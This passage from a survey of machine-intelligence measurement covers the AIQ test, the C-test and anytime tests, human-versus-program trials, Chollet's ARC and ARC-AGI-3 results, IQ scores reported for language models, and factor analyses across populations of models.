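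MC-AIXI matched or beat two rival learning programs on all the problems in the comparison, but most of these problems hardly tested planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler method that compared only first actions, the scores on six of the eight problems changed little or not at all. The clearest exception was a harder tiger problem, in which the agent has to sit to listen and stand up before it opens a door. Its average reward per cycle fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

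Unlike AIXI, MC-AIXI couldn't rely on planning alone to explore, because it looked at most 12 cycles ahead. Its designers therefore made it act at random some of the time. In Pac-Man, almost all of its moves were random at first, and the share fell to half after about 69,000 cycles.

### Turning Υ into a test

Legg also helped turn Υ into a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Other researchers have since used the abbreviation for unrelated tests.

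The first step is to generate environments. Nobody can calculate the weights in Υ, because they depend on *K*. Legg and Veness instead generated programs from random bits, as in the thought experiment behind Solomonoff's prior. Short programs turn up more often this way, so the weights don't have to be calculated.

Avoiding *K* saves a huge amount of computation. The C-test, an earlier test of sequence prediction, did use complexity values, and Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program took over two trillion program runs. The disadvantage of sampling is that we know a program's length but not the true complexity of the environment it produces.

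The programs are written in BF, a minimal language by Urban Müller. Its eight instructions move along a tape of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, read input, write output and repeat other instructions. Any string of instructions with matched loops is a program, which makes BF easy to sample. Legg and Veness added an instruction that puts a random number in a cell, so that environments could involve chance.

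In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward, followed by an observation. In the program `,..`, for example, the comma reads an action, the first dot writes it as the reward, and the second dot writes it again as the observation. With five possible symbols, the rewards are −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100. If the latest action comes first on the input, an agent that always plays the highest symbol earns 100 in every cycle.

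To deal with programs that never finish, Legg and Veness discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also discarded programs that lacked an instruction to read or to write, and deleted pointless code, such as raising a number and immediately lowering it. About 90 per cent of programs ran within the step limit. Because of the limit, AIQ leaves out environments that need long calculations, which Υ includes.

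The agent then plays each environment for a fixed number of cycles, called an episode, and AIQ is its average reward. Υ limits the total reward in an environment to 1, but one can't tell whether an arbitrary program respects this limit. Legg and Veness also rejected discounting, because it gives the least weight to the end of an episode, when an agent has usually learned the most.

Each program comes with a random bit that determines whether all its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of exactly 0 on average. If a program gives a reward of 100 whatever the agent does, the same program with the opposite bit gives −100, and the two cancel out in every agent's score. The best possible AIQ must therefore be below 100, but nobody knows by how much, so a score of 55 doesn't mean 55 per cent of perfect performance.

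### Getting a precise score from fewer runs

Random sampling is slow because halving the error takes four times as many runs. Legg and Veness reduced the number of runs needed by using stratified sampling, which divides the programs into groups, such as short and long ones, and samples more from the groups where results vary most.

Suppose that 70 per cent of programs are short and give scores with a standard deviation of 10, while 30 per cent are long and give scores with a standard deviation of 60. The ideal number of runs for each group is proportional to its share multiplied by its standard deviation. That ratio is 7 to 18 here, so the long programs get 72 per cent of the runs. Each group's average is then weighted by its original share, 0.7 or 0.3, so the extra runs don't bias the score. This allocation gives the same precision as a 70 to 30 split with about 46 per cent fewer runs.

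In the test, this technique made the estimates about four times as efficient. When Legg and Veness scored one of the agents, programs of ten symbols or fewer made up 20 per cent of the runs, compared with almost 40 per cent of the original distribution.

They also ran each program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that lucky and unlucky signs balanced out. When comparing two agents, they tested both on the same programs so that neither scored higher just by getting easier ones.

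### The agents and their ranking

Legg and Veness compared six agents. Random picks its actions at random. Freq usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and doesn't use its observations. Three agents use Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward will follow each action after each observation. Q(0) is the basic version, and Q(λ) also gives credit to earlier actions that led up to a reward. HLQ(λ), which Hutter and Legg designed, sets its own learning rate. The sixth agent is MC-AIXI.

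In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked from lowest to highest were Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. Random scored 0. The charts in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* show the other five scoring between about 35 and 60, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. All five scored lower in shorter episodes, which leave less time to learn, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its complicated model learns slowly.

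MC-AIXI's AIQ rose consistently as it simulated more futures per move, up to 100. Looking further back in its history helped only up to about eight bits, though the confidence intervals were too wide to be sure that the improvement stopped there.

This is modest evidence for the measure, because the result could have been different. If Freq had beaten the learners that use their observations, for example, something would have been wrong with Υ, the sample or the choice of BF. But the expected order came from the researchers' own judgement of six programs, two of which they had helped to design. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct. They didn't check whether AIQ predicts how well the same agents do at anything else, which is how psychologists support the use of IQ scores.

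The scores also can't be extended to people. Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments and found that programs of under five symbols were not very interesting, while many with 30 symbols seemed "quite incomprehensible". A person might do badly on the longer programs because they couldn't make sense of them, and it would be hard to call that a lack of intelligence.

### How far the ranking survives

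Leike and Hutter later proved that an adversarially chosen reference machine can give almost any agent almost any Υ. Legg and Veness already knew of a similar result by Bill Hibbard, and hoped that a simple and natural machine would give sensible scores. They changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, enlarged the observations, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the time limit. They reported qualitatively the same results after every change. But all the machines they tested are variants of BF, and they call their evidence a single data point.

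A different language would emphasise different abilities. A list-based language like Lisp would favour agents that are good with lists, and a rule-based one like Prolog would favour agents that are good at logic. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and simple physics. Such a machine would make the scores more relevant to us, but it would be much harder to build, and its designers would have to decide which features of the world to include.

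Ondřej Vadinský, a researcher in Prague, repeated the experiments with new samples of programs. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) lists how far his best score for each agent differed from the original score.

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
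| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The four simpler agents came within about a point of their original scores, and the ranking by best score was the same. MC-AIXI's results differed more, perhaps because Legg and Veness hadn't published the settings they used for it.

With more symbols, though, the ranking changed, contrary to the original report. Every agent except Freq tended to score lower as the number of possible actions grew, and MC-AIXI's scores fell the most. Vadinský thinks the agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol version.

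MC-AIXI's AIQ score depends heavily on its settings. Vadinský tried 840 combinations with episodes of 100,000 cycles, and the average AIQ was 47.5. In the best large group, the agent planned at least two cycles ahead, explored less over time and looked back only eight bits, and the average was 51.9. In a small group where the agent planned one cycle ahead, never reduced its exploration and looked back further, the average was 26.8. This gap of 25 points is as wide as the range from 35 to 60 in the original charts. An AIQ score therefore describes an agent with particular settings, and two researchers who tuned the same agent differently could rank it first or last.

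Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, concluded that the AIQ test seems reliable overall but depends on the reference machine and its settings. The differences between agents were small, so he suspected that the environments were not complex enough. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, a review from the same year, he still considered AIQ the most suitable practical candidate for evaluating the intelligence of artificial systems.

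*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) tested two agents based on deep neural networks. One used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method for training game-playing programs and robots, and the other used an older and simpler method. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum AIQ as classical Q-learning. The differences were large only when training was short, and PPO learned faster than the older method. This may mean the test has a low ceiling. If the environments that separate these methods in practice are rare in the sample, they hardly affect the average score.

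These studies scored small learning agents, not language models. To apply AIQ to a chatbot, researchers would have to turn streams of abstract symbols into text and decide whether to count the model's training as part of its lifetime. The ranking of Freq and Q-learning does not settle how to interpret the chatbot's score.

### Neural networks trained on random programs

MC-AIXI computes an explicit average over its hypotheses, but a neural network can learn to imitate such an average from examples. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They ran random programs, including some in a variant of BF, and trained networks to predict each output symbol from the ones before it.

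In the earlier example with three programs that fit the data 0101, Solomonoff's method gives a probability of 8/11 that the next bit is 0. If random bits generate the training programs, a 0 will follow 0101 about 8 times in 11. A network that minimises its average prediction error therefore has to learn the same probability, although it never compares the three programs.

Larger networks predicted better, and networks trained on random programs could apply some of what they had learned to other kinds of sequence. For data from prediction suffix trees, where context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions, the large networks came close to that optimum. The same comparison is impossible for random programs in general, because nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions. The training programs also had limited time and memory. In 2025, Peter Bloem's *Universal Pre-training by Iterated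 Random Computation* extended the approach to real data. A network trained first on random computations learned the real data faster.

Some researchers make the bolder claim that ordinary language models, trained on large amounts of human text, also approximate universal prediction. They argue similarly that text comes from many different sources, so a model that predicts all of them well has to behave like a mixture of them. But people and their computers produced this text, not random programs, so the weights in the mixture needn't resemble 2^(−*K*). A language model could predict human writing very well and still be poor at predicting sequences from short programs that no human would write.

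Compression provides some evidence, because a better predictor can store the same data in fewer bits. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. It reduced image patches to 43.4 per cent of their size, against 58.5 per cent for the standard PNG format, and speech to 16.4 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for FLAC. The model generalised impressively from text, but these figures leave out its own size, which was far larger than the files, whereas Solomonoff's theory counts the length of the program that makes the predictions. Images and speech also share many regularities with other data from our world, so success with them doesn't show that the model could handle arbitrary computable patterns.

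*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposes a more direct test for today's leading AI models. It measures how well a model can compress and predict patterns, using increasingly complex problems based on algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Kolmogorov complexity. AIQ also requires an agent to choose actions and deal with their effects, so a high score on one test wouldn't guarantee a high score on the other.

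## Experiments that give people and machines the same test

AIQ and SuperARC score only programs. To put people on the same scale, researchers need tasks that both people and programs can attempt, and a way to grade their difficulty that doesn't depend on how many people get them right. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, was working on this in the 1990s, almost a decade before Legg and Hutter published Υ.

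### Letter series graded by complexity

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test in 1998. The test-taker sees the start of a series of letters and has to give the next letter. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) reprints some of the items with their calculated difficulty.

| Difficulty | Series | Next letter | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m | go forward three letters each time |
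| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | alternate between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g |

These could come from an ordinary IQ test. But the makers of an IQ test find out how hard an item is by trying it on people, whereas Hernández-Orallo calculated the difficulty from the letters. Because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, he used a variant by Leonid Levin that also counts running time:

*Kt*(*x*) = the smallest value of ℓ(*p*) + log₂(steps taken by *p*), over all programs *p* that output *x*

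Suppose a 20-bit program produces a series in 1,024 steps and a 25-bit program produces it in 8. Adding each program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps gives 20 + 10 = 30 for the first and 25 + 3 = 28 for the second, so the longer program has the lower total. No program that is longer than 28 bits or runs for more than 2²⁸ steps can have a lower total, so a computer searching for the lowest one can check the remaining candidates and stop.

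Any letter series, like the number series 2, 4, 6, 8, can be continued in more than one way, so Hernández-Orallo kept only series for which every other pattern that fitted the letters was much more complex than the simplest one. This makes the answer less dependent on the reference machine, because changing the machine can easily reverse a small difference in complexity but not a large one.

The score multiplies the share of correct answers at each difficulty *h* by *h*^*e* and adds up the results. The tester chooses *e*. If *e* is 0, all difficulties count equally. If *e* is 1, difficulty 14 counts twice as much as difficulty 7. With weights like those in Υ, which halve with each extra bit, difficulty 14 would count only 1/128 as much as difficulty 7.

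When people took the C-test, they got fewer items right as the calculated difficulty rose, and those who did well also tended to do well on an IQ test. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, calls these results preliminary. They are still useful evidence, because the difficulty calculation used no data about people and might have been unrelated to what people find hard. The correlation with IQ is less surprising, since many IQ tests contain letter or number series.

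The C-test turned out to be a poor test for machines. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a program that regularly scored close to 100 on IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that a fairly simple program could do well on the C-test too. The C-test also requires no planning, because the test-taker's answers don't affect the letters that follow.

### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University, wanted an interactive test that would work for a human, an ape, a program or an extraterrestrial, however fast or clever it was. The examiner should be able to stop at any time and have a rough score, which would become more accurate if the test went on. They call this an anytime test. They started from Υ and changed most of its parts.

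They objected that Υ gives nearly all its weight to trivial environments. By their estimate, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of up to 4 bits would have about 95 per cent of the weight, so a genius who was bad at simple things would get a low score. Picking complex environments isn't enough to fix this, because an agent may never reach the complex part. If that part opens only after one particular sequence of ten left or right moves, an agent that moves at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it on the first attempt.

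Many environments, such as one that always gives the same reward, also fail to distinguish between agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require that at every point the agent has at least two sequences of actions that lead to different total rewards within a set number of moves. A mistake can still be permanent, but the agent's later actions can always affect its reward. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position where every move leads to a loss. It would pass if losing in 45 moves scored better than losing in 25.

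Environments must also be balanced, which means that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random averages 0. In one example, a robot faces three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty, and presses the button under one of them. The reward is 1 for the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never in the first cell. A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages 1/2, one that always presses the second or always presses the third averages −1/4, and one that presses at random averages 0. A robot that always presses the button under the white ball would get 1 every time.

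Balanced rewards let the tester use the average reward per move instead of the total. If the total couldn't exceed 1, as Υ requires, the average would shrink towards 0 in a long test. Most of the reward would also come early, so an agent would have to collect it before working out how the environment worked.

Legg and Hutter left thinking time out of their definition, but a practical test has to limit it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give each environment a time limit, which creates new ways to cheat. An agent could act at random until its average reward happened to be positive, then do nothing for the rest of the time. To prevent this, they work out what fraction of the time had passed when the agent made its last move, and count only that fraction of its moves, starting from the first. If an agent makes ten moves in the first 6 seconds of a minute and then stops, only its first move counts.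 They also grade environments by a version of *Kt* that includes the slowest response, so that slow environments are unlikely to come up.

Finally, the anytime test adapts to the agent. Psychologists already use adaptive tests, in which a computer sets harder questions after right answers, but they rate the difficulty of questions from earlier test-takers' results, whereas the anytime test derives it from theory. The test begins with a complexity of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, it raises the time limit by half and multiplies the complexity by one plus half the average reward. At complexity 8, for example, a reward of 0.5 raises the level to 10 and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 6. A person can't do anything in a microsecond, but after 35 environments, which take less than three seconds in total, the limit is about a second and a half. After another 11, it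 is about two minutes.

An agent would gain little by failing on purpose to get back to easy environments, because a slight failure lowers the level only slightly, and a failure bad enough to lower it a lot also reduces its score.

The score is the average reward over all the environments, and the level reached is only additional information. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe don't know how long the test would have to run to give a reliable score for a human or an ape.

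### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version to 20 people and a Q-learning program. Legg and Veness also scored this kind of program on AIQ. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

Each exercise takes place on a small network of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move around it and leave rewards in the cells they visit, positive for Good and negative for Evil. Both repeat the same fixed sequence of moves from different starting points. The player can see everything but has to work out which character is which, then try to collect Good's rewards and avoid Evil's. Each person played seven exercises, which ranged from 3 cells and 20 moves to 9 cells and 80 moves. The 350 moves in total were meant to take about 20 minutes.

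The researchers designed the screen to favour neither people nor the program. They gave Good and Evil neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones would have helped people but meant nothing to the program. They marked rewards with obvious signs, such as an upward arrow in a green circle, so that people wouldn't waste effort working out what a reward looked like.

The program did slightly better than the people.

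| | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |

Both scored clearly above the 0 expected from random play. The difference between them was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.506), but this doesn't show that they were equally good. The published test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.05 in favour of people to about 0.09 in favour of the program. With only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for the program or a smaller one for people.

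The number of cells made no clear difference to the scores, but scores tended to fall as the characters' movements became more complex. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured complexity by how far a standard program could compress the sequence. Its correlation with reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning, so it accounted for about 7 per cent of the variance in people's results and 20 per cent in Q-learning's. The researchers suggest that complexity affected people's results less because people remembered earlier exercises, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

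### The test, the measure or our intuition

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so the scores couldn't reflect the real difference between it and a university researcher. They thought the test was not general enough and mainly blamed the choice of environments. Most environments had very simple patterns, and even the complex ones offered no rich interaction, because Good and Evil did not respond to the player's actions.

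The details of the trial support them. The researchers had tuned the program by trying 400 combinations of settings, each in 1,000 sessions with episodes of 10,000 moves, while a person had 350 moves altogether. People are also good at applying what they learned in one task to the next, but each exercise had a new network and new movements, so they had little to carry over. A longer test wouldn't necessarily have helped people, because they found some of the complex patterns very difficult. It might have increased Q-learning's lead, since Q-learning usually needs many moves to learn.

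The result is weaker evidence against Υ itself, because seven equally weighted exercises do not estimate a sum over all computable environments. But the trial also favored simple patterns, as Υ does, and Legg and Hutter had already considered it possible that people would score no higher than some learning algorithms. Someone who accepts their definition could also accept the near-tie.

Our intuition that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning has a lot of evidence behind it. The 20 people could read, drive and plan a holiday, and the program could do none of these. Rejecting every test that contradicts the intuition would still be circular, because a universal test is supposed to replace such judgements. Given the evidence here, though, the near-tie counts most against the test, somewhat against weights that favour simple patterns, and hardly at all against the intuition.

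In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo later proposed weighting tasks by the complexity of their solutions instead of their environments, an idea Legg had already seen some merit in. In a letter series the two complexities are the same, because the rule that generates the letters is also the solution. For interactive tasks, he defines difficulty as the length of the shortest program that does acceptably well. An agent whose program is 80 bits long cannot do acceptably well on a task with a difficulty above 80, because its own program would then be a shorter solution. An agent's success rate must therefore fall to zero at some difficulty, so one can add up its success rates over all difficulties without getting an infinite total or giving the easy tasks extra weight.

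This stops trivial tasks from dominating the score, but infinitely many tasks can have the same difficulty. One of Hernández-Orallo's options is to weight the tasks within each level by 2^(−*K*), but then the reference machine affects the score again. Finding the shortest acceptable solution is also rarely possible.

### Universal psychometrics

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues hoped their trial would start a series of experiments with other programs, children and apes. They suggested calling the new discipline "universal psychometrics". The trial was part of the anYnt project, which ran from 2009 to 2011. The long-term aim, according to the project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, was for science to measure apes, humans and machines in a universal and practical way.

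Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, thought that existing tests in psychology lacked a mathematical foundation or couldn't be given to every kind of subject, and that most had both faults. Their solution was to keep the tasks the same and change how each subject sees and answers them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, use Legg's example of Stephen Hawking, whom a conventional test would have underrated.

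After the near-tie, the group also proposed a "Darwin-Wallace distribution", meant as a richer and more realistic source of environments than random programs. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes experiments inspired by it, in which several learning programs competed and cooperated while the researchers varied how intelligent the other agents were. Social tasks like these are harder to master with a fixed routine, but an agent's score then depends on which other agents take part, much as an IQ depends on the norm group.

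Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, acknowledges that very few people have adopted these tests, and that AI researchers still mostly compare machines with human performance. He thinks this comparison works badly once machines overtake people. One program reached the maximum score of 999,990 in Pac-Man, while estimates for people are about 15,700 on average and 266,330 at best. The program's score is about 64 times the average and nearly 4 times the best, but neither ratio measures how much better the program is, because the points in a game are arbitrary. In image recognition, people supply the correct answers, so a program can beat the average person only where that person disagrees with other people.

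### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. In simplified form,

intelligence = the average over tasks of skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

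Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond what one could infer from the training. Priors are whatever was built into the system that helps with the task, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both have priors of 0.1. If the first needed experience of 0.2 and the second needed 1.4, they score 2 (0.6/0.3) and 0.4 (0.6/1.5). The first system is five times as intelligent on this measure, though both would get the same score on an ordinary test of skill.

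Chollet admires the methods of psychometrics, such as its checks on reliability and validity, but, like Legg and Hutter, he objects to giving human tests to machines. A developer can give a machine almost any skill by programming in the solution or supplying enough training data, so the machine's score mainly reflects the developer's work.

He objects to universal measures like Υ on the grounds that all intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialised. People are very good at finding short routes through a set of points, for example, but they do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. He concludes that a useful test should cover tasks of the kind people deal with, and that everyone taking it should start with similar knowledge. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take the opposite view and describe SuperARC as "human-agnostic".

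Υ also rewards efficient learning, but it doesn't deduct anything for knowledge that a designer built in, so Chollet's objection still applies to a system that starts the test with years of training. His own formula is no easier to apply, because it measures priors and experience by Kolmogorov complexity, so it can't be computed exactly and depends on a reference machine. Hernández-Orallo places Chollet's formula in the same line of work as the C-test and Υ.

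Chollet's practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), doesn't use the formula. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to make the tasks require only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as the idea of an object, counting and basic geometry. Giving only a few examples per task limits the experience available during the test, but not what a system learned beforehand.

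### ARC-AGI-3

AI systems eventually solved nearly all of these puzzles. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, verified that the language model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1. This fits a pattern Hernández-Orallo described in 2020, in which researchers replace a benchmark with a harder one as soon as machines reach the human level.

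The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the static puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people, which brings the test closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that humans can solve all of the environments, which doesn't mean that every person solves every game. This result also isn't directly comparable to an AI score of, say, 30 per cent, because a system can finish a game and still lose points for using too many actions.

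| Date of result | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model the current state of the game, returns the model's actions and manages what the model can remember. The foundation uses the same standard harness for all companies, and treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. The other harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The Next Web (2026) highlighted the difference in an article headlined *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

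OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation says it isn't claiming that the model is AGI. The lower score is better for comparing models, and the higher one shows that a machine can now play these games about as efficiently as the human standard requires. Which score describes GPT-6 Astra depends on whether its memory software is part of the agent. Hawking's speech equipment raises a similar question, but it only passed on his answers. Software that decides what a model remembers may help solve the game.

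The rise from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months is too large for scoring details to explain, but it doesn't show how much more efficient the models became at learning in general. Their developers may have trained them on many similar games. Chollet's formula would count that training as experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions taken during the test.

### Interface, instructions, motivation and prior knowledge

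The harness gap of 37 points is an unusually clear measurement of how much an interface can matter. Nobody knows how large the effect was in the 2011 trial. People saw a picture of the cells, while Q-learning received a description of each cell's contents and treated every different description as a new situation. Nine cells allow 729 arrangements of the player, Good and Evil, but the exercise lasted only 80 moves. The program might have learned faster if the description had given only the positions of Good and Evil relative to the player. Researchers could check for an interface effect by giving the same program, or the same people, two different interfaces, which would be equivalent to testing for measurement invariance between human groups.

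Instructions create another difference. The people in the trial read an explanation before they started. The program didn't need one, because its designers had already programmed it to identify the reward and maximize it. ARC-AGI-3 gives no instructions to anyone, but an adult who has played video games will still guess that a moving square is the player and that running out of energy is bad.

Q-learning also can't get bored, because it only calculates how to increase reward, while a person has to stay interested in an arrow in a green circle for 20 minutes. To test an ape, the tester has to convert numerical rewards into something the animal wants. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest giving nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward up to 1/3, and two pieces above that. But an ape that has eaten enough may stop trying.

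Prior knowledge is the hardest of these to equalise. A tester can reset a program between exercises, but people keep what they have learned. Infants have no prior knowledge of games and puzzles, but they would have trouble with the controls. Large language models, however, have an advantage over people because they have been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including a great deal about games and puzzles.

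## Human intelligence tests and factor analysis applied to AI systems

Sanghi and Dowe's 2003 program for answering IQ tests had fewer than a thousand lines of code. It used separate rules for common types of question, such as continuing a number series, and could do nothing else. It averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests.

The program's IQ scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, presumably because its rules covered more of the questions in some tests than in others. One person's scores on different IQ tests seldom differ by close to 53 points, because the tests correlate strongly across people. The program had no general ability that would make its scores similar across tests.

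In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, challenged the makers of IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson to let it take an IQ test, and suggested using a new battery that its programmers hadn't seen. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet*. They cited the 2003 program and argued that IQ tests rely on assumptions that are safe to make only about people. Unseen questions would make special-purpose rules harder to write, but the battery would still consist of tasks that psychologists had picked to measure differences between people.

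Today's language models can write essays, write code and solve puzzles, so the objection that a good IQ score reflects one narrow trick is weaker than it was. Researchers still have to find out what a particular score implies about a model's other abilities, because the correlations they would use to infer this were measured in people.

### IQ scores for language models

In April 2025 Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI gave OpenAI's o3 model an IQ of 136 on Mensa Norway's public online test, but 116 on a test that was not on the internet. The two tests may not be equally hard, but one would also expect a higher score on the public test if the model had seen its questions, or discussions of them, during training, which AI researchers call contamination. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns's 2025 master's thesis at Oxford, also cites studies in which trivial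 changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores.

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, reports IQs from 85 to 121 for models including GPT-5. These figures are unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an IQ of 121 by the usual formula but 81 by a method that accounts for the difficulty of each question. Four of the eight ranked models have an IQ of exactly 85, 100 or 115, which looks more like a default in the calculation than a measurement. The tables also contradict Reddy's example of a wordy but correct answer that fails strict marking and passes lenient marking. In the tables, every model gets full marks for knowledge under strict marking and loses many marks under lenient marking.

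The formula 100 + 15*z* turns any raw score into an IQ, even if the test-taker doesn't belong to the population used to set the norms. Those norms also depend on age, and nobody has explained which age group's norms, if any, should apply to an AI model.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models from 2025 a version of Raven's matrices. One form of the test used pictures, and another used patterns of letters and other symbols. The symbol version came with eight possible answers or with none. These are the shares of correct answers for three models and for groups of nine people.

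| | Eight options | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| People | 43.0% | 44.4% |

GPT-5 ranks last of the three models when answer options are given and first when they are not. If the nine people were treated as a norm group, Claude Sonnet 4 would have an IQ of 112 with options and 95 without. Nine people are far too few for norms, but the gap shows how much the format could matter. The ranking also isn't entirely fair, because the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for Claude and Grok after both models had used up their text allowance by reasoning at too great a length.

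The picture version reversed the comparison with people. An earlier study had found that people solve about 81 per cent of such picture items, so they seem to find pictures much easier than symbols, whereas the models did better with symbols. The two versions used different puzzles, which may explain part of the difference. But if the picture format itself helps people and hinders models, the test fails measurement invariance, and a model's rank among people would depend on which version the tester chose.

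A memory test in the same study had a similar problem. The test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. Language models have no memory between moves, so Haznitrama and colleagues gave them a record of all previous moves. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 without the record and 0.98 with it, so most of their difficulty was in remembering. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version even with the record. A low score therefore suggests that a person forgot earlier moves, but that a model had trouble reading or using the information available to it.

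The researchers also checked whether the same conditions were hard for people and models. Two people's scores across the conditions typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar correlations with people, at 0.72 and 0.79, while the other eight models had correlations near zero or negative. This suggests that human tests may suit some models better than others, though the evidence comes from eleven people and a handful of conditions.

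### AI models as the population

Researchers can study what a model's score on one test implies about its other abilities by applying factor analysis to a population of models instead of people. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

Kearns credits Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) with the first analysis of this kind. The team included Andrew Conway, who helped develop process overlap theory, and Hernández-Orallo. They studied 29 language models, found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, and extracted three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few test-takers. The largest factor, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a language model's size, measured by the number of adjustable values in its network.

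David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. They tried to divide the benchmarks among abilities from the CHC model, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A structure with a general factor and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge fitted well. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. Krakauer reads their results as evidence of general achievement more than of general intelligence, because the models showed little sign of fluid ability.

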